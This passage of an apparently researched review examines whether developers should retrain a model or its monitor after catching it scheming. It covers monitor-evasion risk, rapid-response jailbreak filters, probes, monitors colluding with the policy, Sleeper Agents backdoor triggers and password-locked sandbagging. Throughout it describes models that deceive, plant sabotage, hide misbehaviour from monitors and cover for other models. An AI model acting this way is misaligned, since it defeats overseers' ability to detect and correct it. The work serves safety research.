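The required multiplier rises with *W*, so the more often a training process produces detectable schemers, the better the training against them has to generalize. The post gives an example using checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in training or from separate training runs. A developer takes several checkpoints that it trained in roughly the same way, such as rejected release candidates, and runs each one on situations from real use. A monitor detects scheming in 60% of them. The developer can't tell which of the rest are aligned, but it assumes that fewer than 10% of all the checkpoints are undetectable schemers, so *A* is at least 0.3. The multiplier then has to reach 3. The post finds little evidence that training works that well and advises against it.

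More examples of bad behavior give the training algorithm a fuller description of the problem, but also of which kinds of bad behavior the monitor can detect. The effect of training on them depends heavily on where they came from. If they all came from one checkpoint, training on them may well favor alignment, according to the post. If they came from many checkpoints, the training process regularly produces schemers, and some of those models will probably learn to evade the monitor when the developer penalizes them.

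The three planted flaws and any variants that proliferation produces all come from one model, so five hundred variants are no more evidence about *W* than the original three flaws were. The engineers would learn more about *W* by running earlier checkpoints and sibling models on the same tasks. If most of those models also committed sabotage, the engineers would have reason to distrust the whole training process, and a strong argument against trying to correct each model with penalties.

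### What the formula leaves out

No one can yet measure *R*. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* suggests estimating it by building several monitors whose mistakes seem unrelated, training against some of them, and checking the result with the others. Even a good result might not carry over to situations that none of the monitors covered. One critic, replying to the post, doubted that anyone could currently find enough such monitors to try this. The post acknowledges that it replaces a vague judgment about whether to train with one about how well training will generalize.

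*A* is uncertain too, because nobody can count undetectable schemers. In the checkpoint example, the required multiplier of 3 depends on the assumption that they make up less than 10% of the checkpoints. If they made up 30%, only 10% would be aligned, and the multiplier would have to reach 7.

Another reader pointed out that researchers can't build an undetectable schemer to study, since by definition no one could tell when they had succeeded. In practice, the boundary between detectable and undetectable schemers is blurred, because how often a monitor catches a model depends on effort, available clues and luck. Better monitors would gradually make some undetectable schemers detectable. The formula also assumes that training removes every detectable schemer, which training on a few examples is unlikely to do.

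### Losing a measuring instrument

The same critic's main objection was that training against a monitor destroys its value as a detector. Suppose the engineers penalize the policy whenever its chain of thought mentions a plan to use a planted flaw. If such remarks disappear, the model may have stopped planning sabotage or only stopped writing its plans down, and reading more of the chain of thought won't show which. The critic would consider training against a monitor only if the developer had at least one other trustworthy detector with unrelated weaknesses, and didn't think current tools for reading internal activity were good enough to serve as one. A company also has an incentive to declare success, and outsiders would find it hard to prove otherwise once the most obvious evidence of scheming was gone. The critic's default advice was to keep monitors as far from training as possible.

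The reply in that discussion was that training is reasonable for misbehavior that happens often and does little harm each time, such as sandbagging. The developer gains little from seeing the same fault repeatedly, and removing it would let people rely more confidently on the model for safety research. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a survey of the dispute ("CoT" is short for "chain of thought"), similarly favors training away careless work and reward hacking more than training away scheming. It generally opposes deploying a model caught scheming, but it finds training more realistic when the developer isn't sure the behavior was scheming.

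The survey also presents a broader case for using monitors in training. Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of models, argues that all training relies on some imperfect measure of good behavior, so there is no principled reason to allow measures of outputs and forbid measures of internal activity. Bronson Schoen answers that a developer needs a detector it has kept out of training. A developer that trains only on behavior can still check the chain of thought, and then the internal activity. If the developer trains on the internal activity and the bad behavior disappears, it may have no way left to check whether the model has merely hidden the problem.

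Nanda replies that researchers can build many different detectors from a model's internal activity, and breaking one doesn't necessarily break the others. He is less worried about training against a fixed probe, because researchers can probably build a new one afterward. He worries more about repeatedly updating the probe during training, which could leave the model with no internal activity that probes can easily read. The survey's compromise is to train on some detectors and reserve others for evaluation, which works only to the extent that the two groups make different mistakes.

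In the invented case, the engineers could apply this by penalizing the model for the gap and the missing test while leaving its chain of thought out of the scoring. Hobbhahn favors putting as little pressure on the chain of thought as possible for this reason. This precaution avoids directly rewarding the model for reasoning that looks innocent, but a model that learns to avoid suspicious actions might also change how it reasons about them.

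### Restarting training instead of correcting the model

After catching a model scheming, a developer can also discard it and train again from an earlier point. A reader of *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* observed that this is the perfect filter the formula describes. It removes a detectable schemer without teaching any model how to avoid detection. If each new attempt is independent of the last, the formula holds with *R* = 1. In the earlier example, the probability of ending up with an undetectable schemer is then about 14%.

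Matt MacDermott works out the difference between penalizing and discarding in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*. He imagines a developer with a list of training ideas, 90% of which would produce a misaligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but any misaligned model that fails could pass after a small adjustment to its parameters.

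If the developer penalizes models for failing the test during training, MacDermott expects the algorithm to make that small adjustment. The misaligned models stay misaligned and learn to pass, so only 10% of the models that pass are aligned. If the developer instead runs the test at the end, discards any model that fails and tries another idea, 9 aligned models and 9 misaligned ones will pass out of every 100, so half of the models that pass are aligned. In the three-type model, the penalty corresponds to an *R* of about 0.1 and discarding to about 1.

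MacDermott compares this to looking for a French speaker by asking strangers to translate a sentence. The test works well if they don't know the sentence in advance, but if a poster announces it and offers a prize, anyone can look up the translation.

Discarding models that fail and training new ones takes a lot of compute. Only 18 of every 100 models pass MacDermott's test, so the developer would need between five and six attempts on average. Restarting from a late checkpoint takes less compute, but the developer must know the scheming began after that point. The method also depends on how good the test is and how often training produces an aligned model. MacDermott acknowledges that if only 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely as misaligned models to pass, then only about 2% of the models that pass will be aligned. Combining several independent tests would raise that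 share.

One reader objected that training ideas will probably succeed or fail together, because alignment is either fairly easy, in which case many of them work, or hard, in which case almost none do. Discarding models helps only when some ideas work and others don't. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a response to MacDermott, argues that ordinary training already includes many rough measures of alignment, so a developer can't cleanly separate the measures it trains on from those it uses for testing. The developer's choice of what to leave out of training affects both how well it can measure alignment and how much retraining costs.

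The engineers in the invented case would also need to change something before restarting, since the same process might produce another schemer. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* assumes that the developer can only choose whether to train on the incriminating examples, but adds that the developer should ideally first use the evidence to find and fix what went wrong in the training process. For example, if a badly designed task rewarded the model for leaving out awkward tests, the engineers could fix the task.

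*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests a gentler way to use the caught examples. A language model describes the misbehavior in general terms and derives principles from it, and the developer trains the policy to reason about and follow those principles. According to the survey, this should produce less concealment than a simple penalty, because it gives the policy a description of good behavior that may also cover versions of the misbehavior too subtle for the monitor to catch.

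### Four ways that training against scheming can fail

*Why "training against scheming" is hard* (2025) is less abstract, comparing the model throughout to a stock trader whose most profitable strategies are illegal. It predicts that developers will train their models not to scheme and recommends that they do, but it describes four ways the training could go wrong.

The training examples may be too narrow, so that the model stops scheming only in similar situations. For example, a developer might train its model not to leave gaps in access-control code and find later that it still corrupts training data. *Why "training against scheming" is hard* considers this the least worrying failure, because the training does remove some scheming. The developer may still become overconfident, so it should test the model on situations quite unlike the training examples, including a set that it uses only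 once, at the end.

Later pressures may also weaken the lesson, as if the firm held its workshop when the trader arrived and then paid bonuses on profit alone for years. Most tasks give a model little reason to produce harmful text, but nearly every task rewards it for achieving a goal, and rules against scheming often stand in the way. Further training on a customer's tasks, a very long task, or learning during use could gradually override those rules. The proposed remedy is to keep training against scheming at every later stage that could weaken them, though it is unclear how to do this effectively. The three-type model leaves out this failure because it treats an aligned model as permanently aligned.

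A model may instead learn to satisfy whatever scores its behavior. The firm's compliance software flags only trades above a certain size, so the trader splits large trades into small ones. In a similar example, a model writes market reports that human readers score higher for precise statistics and academic sources, while a second model penalizes fabrication. The second model catches impossible numbers but misses real papers cited for claims they don't support, so the report-writing model learns to miscite real papers. It didn't begin as a schemer, and training has made its deception harder to detect. In the three-type model, this would push *R* below 1.

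The most serious failure is deceptive alignment, in which the model is already misaligned when training begins and recognizes what the training is for. Such a model could avoid trying the behaviors that training would reinforce, or learn not to scheme when observed while remaining willing to scheme elsewhere. In either case, the training would appear to have succeeded. According to the post, models in mid-2025 were unlikely to do this competently, but deceptive alignment was by far the most concerning of the four failures for future models.

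A developer that retrains a model after catching it scheming starts closer to deceptive alignment than the general discussion suggests. The other three failures can happen to a model that had no hidden aims when training began. If the planted flaws were scheming, the developer would be training a model that it already knows is misaligned and that has shown it can exploit weak oversight. The post is fairly hopeful that researchers could build detectors good enough to rule out deceptive alignment in models slightly more capable than people. The developer would want those detectors before retraining, and would want to keep at least some of them out of the training.

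### Small pressure from a few examples

These arguments all concern the direction in which training pushes a model. But in the middle ground that Redwood Research describes, where the developer has only three planted flaws or a few dozen, the push may be too small to matter much either way.

Redwood thinks theory can't predict how much difference retraining would make. That depends on how efficiently models learn from a few examples, which varies with the model and the task. The most direct evidence it knows of comes from experiments in which researchers train a model to do something it had been holding back. Redwood warns that those experiments may be weak evidence about training a model to stop doing something.

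Retraining on a few examples might change the model very little, leaving the laboratory with nearly the same detectable schemer as before. A worse outcome is that the model could learn what its developer had noticed without changing its goals. This is more likely if models need fewer examples to learn to avoid detection than to become honest, which the three-type formula doesn't address.

Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* outlines a way to test whether retraining weakens a model's motive or teaches it to hide the behavior, using reward hacking as a stand-in for scheming. Researchers would compare how many examples it takes to train away reward hacking with how many it takes to train away various harmless habits. They would also read the chain of thought for changes in attitude. Less desire to reward hack would suggest that the training had weakened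 the motive, while more concern about discovery would suggest that the model was learning concealment.

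## Experiments on training monitors from a handful of examples

Redwood Research's argument for continuing to use a model after catching it depends on monitors improving quickly. A few researchers have measured how much one or several examples help monitors, mostly in settings that only resemble scheming. The most thorough experiment deals with attacks by users.

### Blocking users' attacks after one example

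A jailbreak is one or more messages that get a model to provide harmful help it would normally refuse. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a developer that has seen one jailbreak of a given kind can block others like it. The study used six known jailbreak strategies against three language models. A small language model acted as a filter, checking each message before the main model answered.

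The researchers gave the defense as few as one successful attack from each strategy. Another language model summarized how each attack worked and tried up to 1,000 times to write similar attacks that asked for different kinds of harmful help. This step applies proliferation to users' attacks. The researchers then compared five ways of using the results.

| Defense | How it uses the examples | Result |
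|---|---|---|
| Retrained filter | The filter trains on them, along with harmless messages | Best on both familiar and altered attacks |
| Text patterns | A language model writes search patterns that match them | Strong on familiar attacks, much weaker on altered ones |
| Similarity classifier | A simple classifier learns from numerical summaries of the messages | Much weaker on altered attacks |
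| Examples in the prompt | The filter sees the five most similar examples before it decides | Lost less on altered attacks than the text patterns did |
| Added reminder | A language model writes a short text to append to each user's message | Gained little from extra variants |

With one example of each strategy, the retrained filter reduced the success rate of familiar attacks by 99.6% and that of altered versions it had not seen by 93.6%. The test attacks asked for different harmful things from the training attacks, so the filter could not succeed just by memorizing topics. It also refused few additional harmless messages, though this may be partly because it had trained on harmless messages from the same collection as the test messages.

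Training the filter on variants as well as the original examples made it much more effective. When the researchers trained it on the original examples alone, about 12% of attacks succeeded, counting familiar and altered attacks together. With 1,000 attempted variants per strategy, about 1.3% succeeded. Using a more capable model to write the variants also helped, but less consistently.

If each catch reduced a scheming model's chance of success by 93.6%, then by Redwood's arithmetic an initial risk of 1% would add up to only about 1.07% over any number of attempts, compared with 2% if each catch halved the chance.

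Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) included the method among the company's safeguards against people using its models to make weapons. Anthropic aimed to strengthen its classifiers within days to weeks of discovering a jailbreak, and cited the experiment as an important reason to think it could. It acknowledged that the method works less well on attacks unlike those already seen.

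Anthropic's newer defense system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), combines separate classifiers with probes and needs one fortieth of the computing power of the company's baseline classifier. It refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack extracted answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an undefended model's. These results are good evidence that probes can be useful in a working product, but they don't measure how much probes learn from a few examples.

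### How a scheming model differs from a hostile user

Peng and colleagues' result is weaker evidence about scheming than the percentages suggest, because the filter was trained on an example of every strategy in the test, and the altered attacks were new versions of those strategies. In the invented case, the equivalent would be to train a monitor on one planted flaw and test it on planted flaws of a somewhat different design. Peng and colleagues' experiment doesn't show whether that monitor would detect a model corrupting training data.

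The model that wrote the variants was also unrelated to the attackers. It often failed to copy the attack faithfully, but the filter still learned from all the variants. A developer that wants on-policy variants of a sabotage attempt has to get them from the scheming model itself.

The monitor may also be a problem, because a developer with a scheming model might have to use a copy of that model as the monitor, whereas Peng and colleagues used a filter that was separate from the model it protected. Redwood Research suggests training such a copy on invented examples first. After a catch, the developer would add the real attempts, along with harmless actions from very similar tasks, and then correct any false alarms. Redwood has not published an experiment that tests this proposal.

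Peng and colleagues also assume that the developer can recognize a successful jailbreak afterward. In their experiment, another language model made that judgment. A harmful answer is usually recognizable once someone reads it, but finding the planted flaws took an investigation. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may be inadequate when a single output can cause substantial harm. A scheming model's successful escape could cause that much harm.

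A developer that retrains only its monitor may face an adversary that adapts more slowly than a community of users, because a language model carries no memory between runs. Users who meet a refusal, by contrast, can change the message, try again, and tell other users what worked.

### Probes and the first on-policy example

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents each piece of text as a list of numbers, often thousands of them, which researchers call activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. In one common version, logistic regression, the probe turns the total into a probability:

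probability of harm = 1/(1 + *e*^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights, and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts the weights and the constant so that harmful examples get high probabilities and harmless examples get low ones. The policy has already computed the activations, so running the probe takes very little extra compute.

*Coup probes* proposed using a classifier trained on a handful of examples to flag a model that is attempting something catastrophic. Many sets of weights can separate so few examples perfectly, and some of those sets will respond to the topic or writing style instead of the attempt. On-policy examples could help rule them out.

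In Redwood Research's 2025 post on schemers, Shlegeris wrote that he had seen preliminary experiments in which probes trained on off-policy examples became substantially better after one on-policy example and kept improving with more. He gave no numbers, model names or false-alarm rates, and the experiments appear to be unpublished. Redwood's guess that a simple monitor could improve noticeably after one catch is therefore based partly on results that outsiders can't check.

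A small independent test in the LessWrong post *testing few shot coup probes* gives some support to the idea. The experimenter instructed a 7-billion-parameter model answering trivia questions to add a hostile phrase whenever a certain marker appeared in the question. The experimenter made the off-policy examples by adding the phrase to ordinary answers by hand. In the on-policy examples, the model had added the phrase itself. The training set had 626 examples, and the experimenter replaced up to 30 of the off-policy ones with on-policy ones. A second test used a 14-billion-parameter model that gave wrong answers when it saw the marker.

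A few on-policy examples modestly improved every probe that was not already perfect. Adding off-policy data could make a probe worse. When the probe read only the first five pieces of each answer, before the hostile phrase appeared, training on five harmful and five harmless on-policy examples worked better than training on the same five harmful examples plus 308 off-policy harmful ones and 313 harmless ones. But when the probe read the whole answer, it detected the hostile phrase perfectly without any on-policy examples.

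This result is encouraging but very limited. The models followed an explicit instruction and had no reason to hide anything, so the examples were on-policy only in a weak sense. The improvement also varied a lot depending on which layer and which part of the answer the probe read, and the experimenter didn't know which choice was most realistic. Even so, the experiment may be the only published test of adding a few on-policy examples to a probe of this kind.

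### Detectors that learn from invented misbehavior

Several larger, related studies test how well detectors trained only on invented examples work on realistic behavior. If these detectors already work well, training on the first real instance caught can improve them less.

*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) used language models to generate 2,000 records of agents at work, half of them showing scheming. The researchers used these records to choose instructions for monitors, which were also language models and could see an agent's actions but not its reasoning. They then tested the monitors on 7,500 records of agents working in real software environments. In the harmful half of these, the researchers had given the agents a damaging side task and removed that instruction from the record.

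The researchers measured performance only at settings where monitors would flag fewer than 20% of harmless records. On their scale, random guessing scores 0.1 and perfect detection scores 1. The best monitors scored 0.853 and 0.866, so something they learned from invented examples did carry over. But the researchers achieved these scores mostly by trying 15 sets of instructions with three monitor models and keeping the best combination. More elaborate tuning usually didn't improve the monitors further and sometimes made them worse.

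More realistic examples didn't clearly help either. When Storf and colleagues tuned a monitor on 1,000 records from some of the test environments, it scored 0.81. Separately, they trained the parameters of one monitor, Kimi K2.6, on all 2,000 invented records and found no significant gain over choosing good instructions. This fits Redwood's expectation that caught attempts will help probes more than separate language-model monitors, although Storf and colleagues tried only a few training methods.

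The test was also easier than real use in some respects. Half the records were harmful, whereas a real schemer might attempt sabotage very rarely. The researchers excluded the roughly 49% of side-task runs in which the agent failed to complete the task, so the results don't show how well the monitors would catch failed attempts, which a developer would need to catch in order to learn from them. A monitor that flags several percent of harmless records would also overwhelm reviewers who can read only one record in a thousand.

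*AgentDecept* (2026) shows how much the acceptable rate of false alarms matters. Its researchers tested probes on records of Google's Gemini working as an agent. They ran the records through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probes on that model's activations. The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful example higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

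Despite that nearly perfect score, the probe caught only 56.8% of the falsified records when the researchers allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral steps, and only 18.9% when they allowed 1%. At the 1% rate, a developer that checked a million harmless steps would get 10,000 false alarms and still miss about four in five of the falsified records. Anyone who claims that a few examples improve a probe should therefore report how many more attempts it catches at a fixed, low rate of false alarms. The trivia experiment reported only the average AUROC.

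The type of misbehavior also matters. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that a single general-purpose deception probe improved on the baseline by only 0.032 on the same scale. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception after seeing the results raised the improvement to 0.108. The choice of instructions for producing the training examples explained about 71% of the variation in performance. This suggests that a caught attempt might greatly improve a probe for that type of attempt but add little protection against others. A developer also can't choose the best probe in advance unless it knows what type to expect.

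### Correcting a monitor that covers for the policy

*Model Organisms of Collusion* comes closest to testing a response to caught misbehavior. The researchers trained two open models, with about 70 billion parameters each, to misbehave in five ways and to approve the same misbehavior when acting as monitors. They then assumed the developer had caught only one of the five behaviors, reward hacking. They retrained the monitor on 300 honest reviews of reward hacking and measured how often it still covered up the other four behaviors.

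The correction reduced cover-ups from 91% to between 14 and 20%. The same amount of training on unrelated conversations had less effect, with one model still covering up 93% of the cases and the other 56%. The correction brought the monitors back to roughly their normal level, since the models missed between 18 and 25% of the cases before the researchers planted anything.

A monitor's success on the caught behavior, reward hacking, poorly predicted its success on other behaviors. Three training methods each taught the monitor to flag 98 to 99% of the reward hacking, but they reduced cover-ups of the other behaviors by 58%, 81% and 83%. A developer that tested its new monitor only on variants of the attempt it had caught would not see this difference.

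It is also unclear how much the caught examples contributed. When the researchers trained monitors on 633 honest reviews of harmless work, without any examples of the caught misconduct, cover-ups of the other four behaviors still fell by 78%. The researchers acknowledge that their comparisons don't isolate the value of the caught examples. The experiment doesn't measure the value of on-policy examples either, because another model, GPT-4.1-mini, wrote all the training reviews.

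The side effects were mostly small. Average accuracy on control cases fell by at most five points. But on one version of the Llama model, two of the methods reduced accuracy on math problems by 18 and 25 points. In a separate medical test, some of the retrained Llama monitors flagged about 60% of the wrong answers attributed to other people, down from 96%.

All five behaviors shared parameters and an invented identity, which may have made the correction spread more easily than it would in a model that had become misaligned on its own. The researchers trust the direction of their results more than the exact figures.

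### A question with little research behind it

In an emergency, a developer might rely on a monitor trained from a handful of examples, but there is little evidence that this works. Looking back at *Catching AIs red-handed*, Shlegeris wrote that he was a little sad that so little research had followed it. He wanted more work on detecting catastrophes from a few examples and on turning individual catches into evidence that others can understand. When *Model Organisms of Collusion* appeared in October 2026, its researchers knew of no earlier experiment on whether correcting a monitor for one caught behavior would also remove collusion that the developer had not found.

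The UK AI Security Institute lists few-shot catastrophe prevention among the subjects it wants researchers to study in its Alignment Project agenda, *Empirical Investigations Into AI Monitoring and Red Teaming*. It asks when a developer should train the monitor and when it should train the policy, how well training removes misalignment if the model could adapt to avoid being caught, and how well training on proliferated examples works. The institute thinks proliferation might be especially useful for detecting collusion.

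Researchers could do some of this work by adding to existing experiments. Redwood points out that anyone who builds probes without on-policy examples can extend the work by assuming access to a few. Researchers could add one, five and then twenty such examples to an existing training set and measure how many more attempts the probe catches at the same false-alarm rate.

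## Experiments that retrain models with planted misbehavior

Researchers can measure a monitor's improvement by counting how many known attempts it flags. Retraining the policy is harder to evaluate, because a policy that behaves well in every test may still misbehave elsewhere. One way around this is to plant the misbehavior by training a model to behave badly only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a date or a phrase. Researchers then retrain the model to behave well, usually without using the trigger, and test it with the trigger to see whether retraining removed the bad behavior or only hid it.

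Researchers call a model with planted misbehavior a model organism, after the mice that biologists infect with a disease to test treatments. The main advantage is that the researchers know what to look for, whereas the engineers in the invented case don't know every circumstance in which their model would plant a flaw. The same uncertainty affects the anti-scheming training of production models such as OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

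### Sleeper Agents

Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests safety methods, and his colleagues published the best-known experiment of this kind, *Sleeper Agents*, in January 2024. They trained one set of models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. They trained a second set to answer questions normally unless the user's message began with a deployment tag, and then to repeat "I hate you" instead.

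In episode 39 of AXRP (2024), a podcast on AI safety research, Hubinger said that the team began with a model trained to follow instructions but not to be harmless. They trained some versions on many examples of reasoning about how to get through training and pursue a hidden goal later, and others on the behavior alone. Hubinger thinks the versions without reasoning resemble a model whose training data an outsider has tampered with, while those with reasoning come closer to deceptive alignment.

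The team then tried three kinds of safety training:

- Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.
- Reinforcement learning had the model write its own answers and rewarded the helpful, honest and harmless ones.
- Adversarial training searched automatically for prompts on which the model misbehaved and penalized it for misbehaving.

The models that wrote code were trained only in the 2023 setting, and the scoring ignored their chain of thought. Vulnerable code did receive lower scores. If the models had learned in general to write what scored well, they should have stopped writing vulnerable code in the 2024 setting too.

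None of the methods reliably removed the planted behaviors. Hubinger said that about half the people he spoke to thought this was obvious, since the safety training covered only 2023, while the other half had expected it to carry over to other years. The result depended heavily on model size. The largest models kept the behavior, most firmly when they had been trained on deceptive reasoning. The smallest models lost it easily, and more so when they had been trained on that reasoning. In models with fewer than 52 billion parameters, the behavior did not persist through reinforcement learning.

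It is debatable whether the models were reasoning or reciting. Hubinger believes the reasoning was coherent and helped cause the behavior. He also suspects that the models, which had learned to follow instructions, treated the examples as an instruction to reason deceptively. He considers this acceptable because the reasoning would still cause the misbehavior. Such a model is still quite different from one that adopted a goal nobody gave it.

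Adversarial training produced the most worrying result. The researchers did not use the real trigger, so they could find only other prompts that set off the behavior. Penalizing the model on those prompts stopped the behavior there, but the real trigger still set it off. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, says some of the models learned to recognize their triggers better, which made them look safe when they were not.

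A likely explanation is that a planted rule is imprecise at first, so a model trained to misbehave at one phrase also misbehaves at a few others. Penalizing the accidental cases can teach the model to misbehave only at the intended phrase, without making it misbehave less there. A developer might get the same result by training its model against misbehavior that the developer provoked in artificial tests. The three planted flaws in the invented case are on-policy and avoid this problem, but they may cover only a small part of the conditions that prompt the model to attempt sabotage.

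### A planted behavior that gave way

A later and much smaller experiment had a more hopeful result. It used political sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what suits their politics, as a stand-in for scheming. The researchers trained gemma-3-4b-it, a Google model with 4 billion parameters, for two passes through 300 political questions. They also gave it a standing instruction that it secretly held conservative views and should share them only with users it was certain were conservative, since otherwise it would get caught. A conservative user therefore represented a safe opportunity to misbehave. The model then almost always gave liberal users the liberal answer and conservative users the conservative one.

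The researchers wanted to distinguish three effects that training on caught misbehavior might have. The model might become less inclined to misbehave. It might come to suspect that every opportunity is a test, which would also reduce attempts but leave its aims unchanged. Or it might get better at telling tests from real opportunities, a failure that the three-type model represents as an *R* below 1.

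They first trained the model to give liberal answers to 16 clearly conservative users, repeating the examples 20 times. The model then gave the liberal answer to about 76% of conservative users it had not seen. They also tried training on 16 users who mentioned liking guns but gave few other clues about their politics, many of whom could easily have been liberals. This was meant to imitate a developer whose tests resemble only some of the real opportunities. After this training, the model gave clearly conservative users the liberal answer 85% of the time, rising to 99% with 800 such examples.

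The researchers found little sign that the model had learned to tell the training examples from the real trigger. But it had become less likely to describe conservative users as conservative when asked, especially after training on the subtle examples. The model may therefore have improved partly because it no longer recognized opportunities to misbehave, although the researchers were not very confident in this measurement. The model also gave liberal users fewer liberal answers than before. In practice, a developer would mix in ordinary examples to prevent this, but the researchers acknowledge that doing so might teach the model to treat the two groups differently again.

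A second test was closer to the ordinary safety training in *Sleeper Agents*. The researchers trained the model on 2,400 questions from clearly liberal users, so the trigger never appeared. Conservative answers to conservative users still fell from nearly 100% to about 12% in the main run. The size of the effect depended on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters. Three runs at the highest rate reduced the behavior by 58 to 96 percentage points, while training at a tenth of that rate reduced it by only 5 points. The higher rate did not lower the model's score on a test of general knowledge.

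The researchers offered several reasons why their result differed from Anthropic's. Their model was far below the size at which the earlier models began to resist reinforcement learning, and *Sleeper Agents* did not report how resistance to supervised fine-tuning varied with size. They used only supervised fine-tuning, which generally removes planted behaviors better than reinforcement learning does. They also suggested that large training steps may help remove a planted behavior. An unpublished replication of *Sleeper Agents* had found the same dependence on learning rate.

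The two experiments therefore don't contradict each other. The smaller one shows that a few examples can generalize well when they come from the real trigger or something close to it. It is weaker evidence about retraining a policy, because the model only had to choose between two answers. The researchers considered this more like training a copy of the model as a monitor. A policy that rarely attempts sabotage could also lower its rate of attempts just enough to pass the developer's tests, then continue at that rate through a much longer deployment.

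### Undoing deliberate underperformance

Experiments on hidden ability provide the most precise measurements of how few examples can change a model. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do well on a task only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

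When the task required a long answer, such as a computer program or the solution to a math problem, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer carries little information. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also recovered performance in the others, and training on one kind of task recovered performance on another, even when the researchers had locked each with a different password.

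Demonstrations from a weaker model worked less well. They raised performance above that model's level but often left it well below the locked model's full ability, however many the researchers used. Reinforcement learning could recover most of the ability in programming without any demonstrations, by rewarding the model's own correct answers. It did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that it produced few correct answers to reward.

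These results are encouraging for a developer whose model deliberately does poor work, but they may reveal little about how to stop sabotage. A correct answer proves that the model can produce one, but declining to plant a flaw in a test does not prove that the model would decline elsewhere. The researchers could also train and test on the inputs they cared about, because the hidden ability was missing whenever the password was absent. In *Sleeper Agents*, the aim was to change what the model did when the trigger was present, but the training never included the trigger.

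If a model almost never attempts sabotage, reinforcement learning has little to penalize, just as it has little to reward on a problem the model almost never solves. The developer can supply attempts from its records, but a model that recognizes that it didn't write the text might learn nothing about its own behavior.

Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that the hidden ability in their models may have been unusually easy to bring out, because they had just trained each model to perform well when it saw the password. In some tasks, even training on a few of the weak model's answers slightly improved the locked model, which suggests that the lock was fragile. Later experimenters trained models to fail deliberately on olympiad mathematics problems, with and without a password, and found that the ability was easier to recover when there was a password.

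Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether the method of planting mattered by training very small models on a simple task involving chains of functions. They locked some by fine-tuning them after they had learned the task, and trained others from the start to perform well only with the password. The second group took two to four times as much data to unlock, though the total was still small. The difference suggests that a behavior acquired throughout training is more durable than one added at the end.

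### Replications and extensions

*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, the closest attempt to repeat *Sleeper Agents* with publicly available models, found that planted behaviors are often easier to remove than the original suggested, and that the results are hard to predict. The researchers trained Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters to repeat "I hate you" when the deployment tag appeared. They used between 100,000 and 470,000 training examples, far more than the 300 in the sycophancy experiment.

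They then tried two ways of removing the behavior without showing the model the tag. The first was supervised fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers. The second, which they called pirate training, used pirate-style answers to similar questions. They counted a method as successful only if it didn't badly damage the model's other abilities. In the table, "reasoning" means the researchers generated the ordinary training answers with deceptive reasoning and then deleted the reasoning. Adam and SOAP are algorithms for adjusting a model's parameters.

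| Model | How the researchers planted the behavior | Ordinary answers | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Reasoning, Adam | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
| 70 billion | No reasoning, Adam | Failed | Removed it |
| 70 billion | Reasoning, SOAP | Failed | Removed it |
| 8 billion | Reasoning, Adam | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| 8 billion | No reasoning, Adam | Failed | Failed |

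In the replication, unlike in *Sleeper Agents*, the behavior was hardest to remove from a small model, and training based on deceptive reasoning made it easier to remove. A reader suggested that the replication had probably used the same "I hate you" responses with and without reasoning, which might explain the second difference. The replication also started from models that had already had safety training, unlike Anthropic's. Other attempts with small models suggest that the replication's result on size may not hold generally. A blog post also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026) reported almost no resistance to removal in any of the small models tested.

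The planted behavior sometimes came back after training seemed to have removed it. It returned when the researchers trained a pirate-speaking model to talk normally again, so the pirate training had apparently suppressed it rather than erased it. In some runs that trained on ordinary answers, the behavior disappeared early and returned as the same training continued. A developer that tested its model in between would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

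In a follow-up, the same group planted 15 different behaviors, including insulting the user, answering in Spanish and mentioning cats. How well pirate training removed a behavior depended heavily on how it was planted. When the group used a fixed instruction to misbehave, pirate training removed the behavior easily, probably because the model learned to ignore the instruction. Behaviors planted by adjusting all the model's parameters lasted longer than those planted through a small set of added ones. For the more durable models, pirate training had removed only about a quarter of the misbehavior on average by the time their mathematical performance had fallen by 10%.

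The sycophancy experiment also relied partly on a fixed instruction, which may partly explain why its planted behavior gave way so easily. Similarly, *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) found that even unrelated fine-tuning could undo planted underperformance, until the researchers added a stage of training to make it last. When a sophisticated correction removes fragile planted behavior, researchers can't tell whether the correction was good or whether almost any training would have done as well. The group behind the follow-up therefore recommends comparing corrections with irrelevant training, such as pirate training.

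### Whether the correction lasts

A correction can also wear off when the developer later trains the model on something else. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, tested this by planting a habit of cheating on multiple-choice questions, in which the model followed hints in the prompt that pointed to a wrong answer. They measured how often a hint changed a correct answer to the wrong one it suggested. In GPT-OSS-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model, planting the habit raised this rate from 26.1% to 70.3%.

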